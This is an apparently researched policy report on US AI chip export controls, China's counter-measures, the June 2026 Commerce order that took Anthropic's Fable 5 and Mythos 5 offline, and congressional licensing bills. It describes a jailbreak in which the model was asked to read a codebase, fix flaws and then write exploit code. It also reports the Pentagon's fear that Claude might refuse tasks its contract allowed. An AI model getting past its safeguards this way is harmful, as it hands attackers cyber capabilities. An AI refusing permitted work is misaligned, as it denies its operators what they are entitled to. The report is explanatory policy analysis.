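If the H20 was a military risk in April, a payment to the Treasury did not reduce that risk, because neither the chip nor its buyers had changed. The government lifted the block in return for magnets and a promise of money, so judged by what ended the refusal, the block was leverage. Sacks's argument is different because it does concern security, but it would have supported selling the H20 all along and cannot explain why the government blocked it first.

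### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, and of AMD's comparable MI325X. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that Congress first responded less than two weeks later, with a bill by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to give lawmakers a say in such exports.

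The January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that their Chinese customers check who is using the chips, to prevent military use, and shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales. This time the government collects its share as a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. An import tariff avoids the most obvious constitutional objection, but critics still question its legality, according to Khawam.

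The conditions are hard to enforce. Egan and James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented links to its military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no permissive policy could both be enforceable and protect national security. McGuire would ban all AI chip exports to China.

The approved volumes were large. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing figures in November 2026, which the Associated Press reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon says both have links to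 the Chinese military. BIS replied that it had applied the published rule, which imposes significant extra security requirements, and had kept Congress informed.

Few of those chips seem to have reached China. H200 sales there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Beijing had told its technology companies to pause their orders, then gave conditional approvals while reportedly making them buy Chinese chips as well. McGuire read the hesitation as a negotiating tactic, since Chinese developers are short of compute and could use any chip they were offered.

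Beijing's reluctance is also a reasonable response to Sacks's policy. The policy creates leverage only if Chinese companies come to depend on American supply, and the Chinese government knows this. Since chips keep working after the sale, any lasting dependence would have to come from software written for Nvidia hardware and from the need for next-generation chips.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

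Chinese developers also get chips without permission. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about how the trade works. Chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, all outside the United States, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. By one estimate, over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

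That figure is very uncertain. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, but researchers must guess how much remains hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is undetected, and ten times as much if 90% is. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang accepted that smuggling happens but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

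The smuggling estimate is close to the number of chips China can make itself. Khawam calculated that the January rule would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents into China, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026, which implies domestic production of around 450,000. The comparison is rough because the smuggling and production figures cover different kinds of chips. It still suggests that smuggling has been an important source of chips for China, and that legal sales on the scale BIS approved would have supplied more than either smuggling or domestic production.

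A Chinese company could also use AI chips without smuggling or a licence by renting time on them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that this was lawful even for a company barred from buying the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, sold computing power to Chinese firms this way. American investigators were also examining whether it had diverted chips to China.

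Huang stepped down as chief executive in November 2026 amid reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and soon returned. Within days of the departure, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the first policy response to the scandal. They took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Bessent then said the proper restrictions were in place, a week after complaining that the department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

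Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked at the hearing why the government had let Nvidia put profit before security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's testimony gives some support to the worry behind her question. He said that Trump had telephoned him twice during his short absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A government this interested in who runs a company is probably not the best judge of whether that company should get its licences.

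### Are chips still a chokepoint?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that the controls are losing value as leverage. Smuggling is widespread and profitable. Developers improve their models through better algorithms as well as more hardware, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model despite the controls. Countries also gain from using AI widely, which often takes only small models. The US government changes its policy so often that allies in the supply chain can't plan around it and have reason to build their own AI infrastructure.

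DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the export controls than it seems. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1, its best-known system, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its success therefore shows mainly that the first threshold was badly set. Egan notes that R1 arrived just over four months after OpenAI's o1 with roughly the same performance, but quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the problem and that chip bans were.

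Egan cites research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A laboratory with an eighth of its rival's compute would need three halvings, or about two years, before it could train a model as good as the rival's present one, and the rival would have moved on by then. Copying an existing model's outputs can shorten the delay, as DeepSeek may have done with OpenAI's. Restricting a laboratory's compute would therefore delay even a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

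American controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead while Chinese companies find ways to narrow the gap, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of China's compute shortage. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls that shortage the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States.

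Advocates of tight control have interests too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Khawam points out that AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, while chipmakers profit from the sales. That interest doesn't make Amodei wrong. The delay looks real, and Chatham House's own proposals, which include compute thresholds and checks on who rents frontier systems, would work only if chips were still scarce enough to control. Chatham House's complaint about inconsistency is harder to answer, because each reversal since 2025 has given China a reason to build factories without giving the United States the full benefit of a cut-off.

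### China's counter-leverage

China produces most of the world's refined rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States and Europe were stopping production lines for lack of magnets. The July decision on the H20 followed, and if Lutnick's account is right, China had used its control over rare earths to get the United States to relax its export controls on chips.

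That October, China went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value. It would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and at the end of the month the two governments agreed to suspend some of their controls for one year. China suspended its new rules, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The United States had temporarily given up an export control in return for minerals.

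In October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on AI itself. The draft adds 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could still apply for a licence to export technologies that are restricted but not banned. Chinese companies could keep serving foreign customers through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The consultation ended on November 15, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day Beijing published the draft.

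China's reasons sound much like American ones. The commerce ministry cited misuse, including AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the official position that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. The draft gives China much less leverage than rare earths do, because many of China's best models are already public and American companies have better ones. The draft would matter more to countries that rely on cheap Chinese AI, particularly if Beijing later restricted access to its newest models, which Reuters reported it had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July.

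### Congress asks for its own veto

In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away" export controls to China. The White House answered that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history, and that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad. Despite this dispute, there was broad agreement in Congress. On December 3, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, supported a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

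The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, covered in a later section, would require companies to track exported chips. The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. After that, according to Roll Call, the United States would apply its own controls to those companies. The Dutch government, which has objected, would still issue the licences but would no longer be free to disagree with Washington about them. China is expected to provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of Washington's decision.

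None of this was law as of December 4. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. This year industry groups again lobbied against the bills, with Anthropic a notable exception.

An outright ban on Blackwell chips would leave the president nothing to trade for 18 months. The 30-day review is much weaker. Mast's committee copied it from the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to stop a sale since the 1970s. None has succeeded, because a president can veto them. Khawam explains that legislators have their real influence in an informal step beforehand. If the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee objects in private, the State Department generally doesn't proceed until they have settled the matter.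 If chip licences come to work the same way, a few legislators will each be able to hold up a sale worth billions of dollars and ask for something in return.

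## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. The order came in the same kind of letter the department had used to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, but since then American developers have had good reason to consult the government before releasing a powerful model, although no law requires it.

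### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had planned to sign on May 21. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns.

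*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

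The section on frontier models ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### From a ban on foreigners to a shutdown for everyone

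In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, it released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with extra protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

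The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

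The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A bank in Ohio might use Fable 5 through one account for thousands of staff, some of them foreign citizens. Anthropic could not tell who was typing, so it cut off customers like this too. Financial sanctions cause similar overcompliance. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made American customers notice an order that was formally about foreigners.

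The ban on foreign staff could also have worked against its own aim. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the ban might have kept some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards from working on the model.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a company-specific notice that the export-control agency BIS had sent fairly often to stop particular chip sales. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS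 had never used those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

Under American law, a company that shows controlled technology to a German engineer in its California office makes a "deemed export" to Germany, even though nothing crosses a border. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Because of this rule, an export order could apply to people working at Anthropic's headquarters.

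It is much less clear that using a model remotely is an export. A programmer in Berlin who sends Fable 5 a question gets back only text, while the model weights stay where they are. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as not being an export if the user received neither the technology nor the source code. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology and was still pending in June. The House had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

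The government's best legal argument concerns the models' answers. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. Working instructions for an attack might therefore count as technology, and sending them to someone in Berlin might count as an export. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would justify only blocking dangerous answers, which Anthropic's classifiers already tried to do. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that the classifiers didn't work well enough.

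The procedure was also doubtful. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria.

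Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer was incomplete because the lawmakers were asking about the emerging-technology ground, which has its own process. In practice, one department could withdraw a product used by millions without any other department's agreement.

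### Two accounts of the flaw

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Speaking for the administration, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein, who quotes him. In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. The administration then issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, by his account.

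Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. By its account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and said nobody had found one in Fable 5. It warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can entirely prevent such jailbreaks.

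Two weeks of testing supported the company's account. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the order did not deny Chinese military intelligence the ability that prompted it, because a Chinese model already had that ability.

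Officials could still reasonably have worried that someone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might eventually reach abilities that Kimi lacks, because Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and told Congress that the government assesses frontier models independently, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

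Anthropic's technical case is the more detailed of the two, but neither of its public accounts addresses the charge that it refused to act. The charge matters because an order is easier to defend if it follows a refused request than if it comes without warning. Anthropic also trained a new classifier within those two weeks that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. If Anthropic did refuse a fix on June 12, it refused one it could deliver fairly quickly.

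### The terms of release

| Date | Government decision | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | None | Public release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Licence needed for all foreign nationals | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Exemption for a list of organisations | Off for everyone | More than 100 US institutions |
| June 30 | Order withdrawn | Public again from July 1 | Access restored, with wider access under discussion |

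The June 26 letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter covered government agencies and major companies. It did not restore access to Fable 5. The letter also showed that Commerce could restrict access more precisely than it had on June 12. A developer can enforce a list of approved organisations but not a ban by nationality.

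Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give government testers wider pre-release access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

The new classifier and the testing commitments fit a safety purpose far better than the revenue share that ended the H20 dispute. The compute is worth money, but Anthropic offered it for security research. The least clear term is in Lutnick's letter of June 26, where he wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Axios notes that he did not elaborate. A commitment about releases could mean giving the government advance notice or a continuing say over when Anthropic's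 products come out. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which further partners could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic had little time to bargain because it had confidentially filed to go public and was earning nothing from its best products while they were offline.

The courts had no chance to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Courts may never rule on a short but damaging refusal, because the target settles first. Without a ruling, the department can make the same legal claim again.

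### The supply chain risk dispute

Many people suspected the June order was revenge, because the government had already tried to punish Anthropic that year. The fullest account of that earlier attempt is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

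On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military decisions and announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. This ban worked like secondary sanctions on Anthropic's customers and suppliers.

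Hegseth's complaint about a private veto raises a fair question, because a democracy has good reasons not to want a supplier deciding which military operations may go ahead. But Anthropic had no technical veto. The government did not dispute in court that the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The restrictions were only contract terms, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

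The statute Hegseth used was meant to be applied to adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misapplied the statute. The government's own documents weakened its case. In the memorandum justifying the label, Under Secretary Emil Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal. The threat to declare Claude essential to national defence was also hard to reconcile with the claim that it was dangerous to use.

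On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a case about a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority found "ample support" for a national-security risk, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

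The two courts disagree about how seriously to take the fear of sabotage, but their rulings are partly compatible. The Pentagon may stop using a supplier it distrusts, and the California court never denied this. That court objected to the effort to cut the company off from other agencies and from private business as punishment for criticism.

### Was the June order revenge?

Hegseth seemed to treat the export order as part of the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing the threat it was addressing and the steps that would resolve it.

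Much of the other evidence suggests that revenge was not the motive. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Commerce rather than the Pentagon issued the order, and Anthropic's relations with much of the government had improved since February. Amodei had held what Anthropic's court filings called constructive talks at the White House in April, and the NSA had reportedly started using Mythos. The government also withdrew the order within three weeks, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to punish Anthropic. In the same month as the order, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model, though the two had no comparable public quarrel.

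The case that officials were retaliating against Anthropic is therefore strong for February and much weaker for June. In June they probably reacted in a hurry to an alarming report, although the earlier quarrel may have made them quicker to give an order. A grudge could explain why Anthropic received a threat of prosecution when OpenAI received a request, but that depends largely on Sacks's disputed claim that Anthropic also received a request first and refused it.

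A public rule would make such suspicions easier to test. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on them, which would apply to every developer. With such a rule, Anthropic or the government could have shown whether GPT-5.5 met the same description.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, so the delay was formally voluntary.

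Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic served as an unspoken threat behind that request. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they don't follow the executive order's pathway. The government can use this kind of leverage with almost no effort because it has already carried out the threat once.

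Critics on the right saw the same problem. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had predicted that the June order would create an involuntary approval system complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are". On this view, even the administration didn't know what would satisfy it. A developer can't simply meet undefined requirements and go ahead, so it has to keep officials content.

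The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which describes how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly make approval depend on what a model says about politics. Before an election, they could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that any has happened. But an unpublished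 framework would make such abuse hard to detect, and the California ruling documents the same administration's attempt to punish an AI developer for its opinions.

Both Conner and Anthropic would keep some form of government veto. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models judged unacceptably risky in third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Several bills now in Congress, covered in the next two sections, would write a licensing or shutdown power into law.

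### Allies without access

The order cut off friendly governments and companies along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that cyber defenders in partner countries lost a tool for protecting their systems, and that every organisation that regained access on June 26 was American. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington. The administration had worried that a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

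Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before that month's G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". Europe can't replace a frontier model quickly because American companies mostly control the chips and data centres needed, but it could switch to openly released models for less demanding work. Although the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, it gave foreign hospitals, banks and ministries that relied on hosted American models a reason to keep a substitute ready.

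### External auditors by December 31

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on what the president calls super intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying it out under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. When the force began work in October, it told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

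The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by December 31, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

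Outside auditors could supply some of the evidence that was missing in June. An auditor who had already tested Fable 5 could have told the government whether Amazon's method also worked on GPT-5.5. But *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the companies will hire their own auditors, and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety standards. A company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House has considered making the accord binding. In the meantime, Commerce can still send another letter.

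## A licensing authority for frontier AI and its capture by leading developers

Congress could replace the Commerce Department's letters with a law that sets out in advance what developers must show before releasing a frontier model. By early December 2026, members had put forward three substantial proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The usual objection to a licensing authority is regulatory capture. The largest developers know the most about the technology and have the most to gain from shaping the rules, so they might end up with a regulator that protects them from competitors. This concern is stronger because their leaders were among the first to ask for licences.

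### The early case for licences

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the idea of licensing AI famous at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when he proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. The agency would test for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the developers. Altman wanted the threshold set high enough to exempt start-ups and open-source projects.

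Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to run such an agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, warned that Congress might only appear to act while imposing burdens that kept small companies out.

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a fuller argument that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why ordinary product law might act too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and a model can spread fast once someone publishes or steals it. They proposed official safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly through licences. The safeguards they proposed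 included risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring. They thought licensing suited only the riskiest activities and warned that it could lead to capture.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for a government power to block developers, based on third-party assessments. Under his plan, a developer could apparently go ahead unless the government objected, whereas Altman's plan would require it to wait for permission. A slow regulator would therefore delay developers under Altman's plan and expose the public to risk under Amodei's.

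OpenAI's support for licensing did not last. After 2023, Washington came to worry more about overregulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. A year later an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, according to Just Security. These reversals count against the theory that licensing was always a plan to shut out competitors, because OpenAI seems to have adjusted its position to whatever rules looked likely at the time.

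### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. That week Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan had published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

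| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for release | Prior approval required | Model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards, but government can block a model |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
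| Who would presumably pay for tests | Developers | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges fees | Developers |

A developer could presumably appeal to the courts under any of them. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets anyone harmed by a federal agency's final decision challenge it in court, although Congress removed most of that right for export controls. Citizens who thought the regulator had approved a model too easily would find it harder to sue, because federal courts require proof of a concrete injury. Appeals therefore put more pressure on a regulator to approve a model than to reject it.

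MONITOR is the only full licensing system of the three. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it covers models that a company uses only internally and makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' November outline promised civil penalties, due process and emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. For that period the department would have a veto without most of the testing system meant to guide it, which is roughly what it had in June. (The next section covers the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate shutdown bill.)

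SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. It could effectively ban fully automated AI research. This power would do more than any other in the three proposals to slow a dangerous race, but it could also protect the leading companies. Suppose one company trains with 100 units of compute and a rival with 50, and the regulator lets each increase its compute by 50% a year. If both grow at the limit, they will have 225 and 112.5 units after two years, so the rival will still have half the leader's compute and no legal way to catch up. A common ceiling would let it catch up. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby over whether the regulator limits growth rates or sets a ceiling, even though the choice looks technical.

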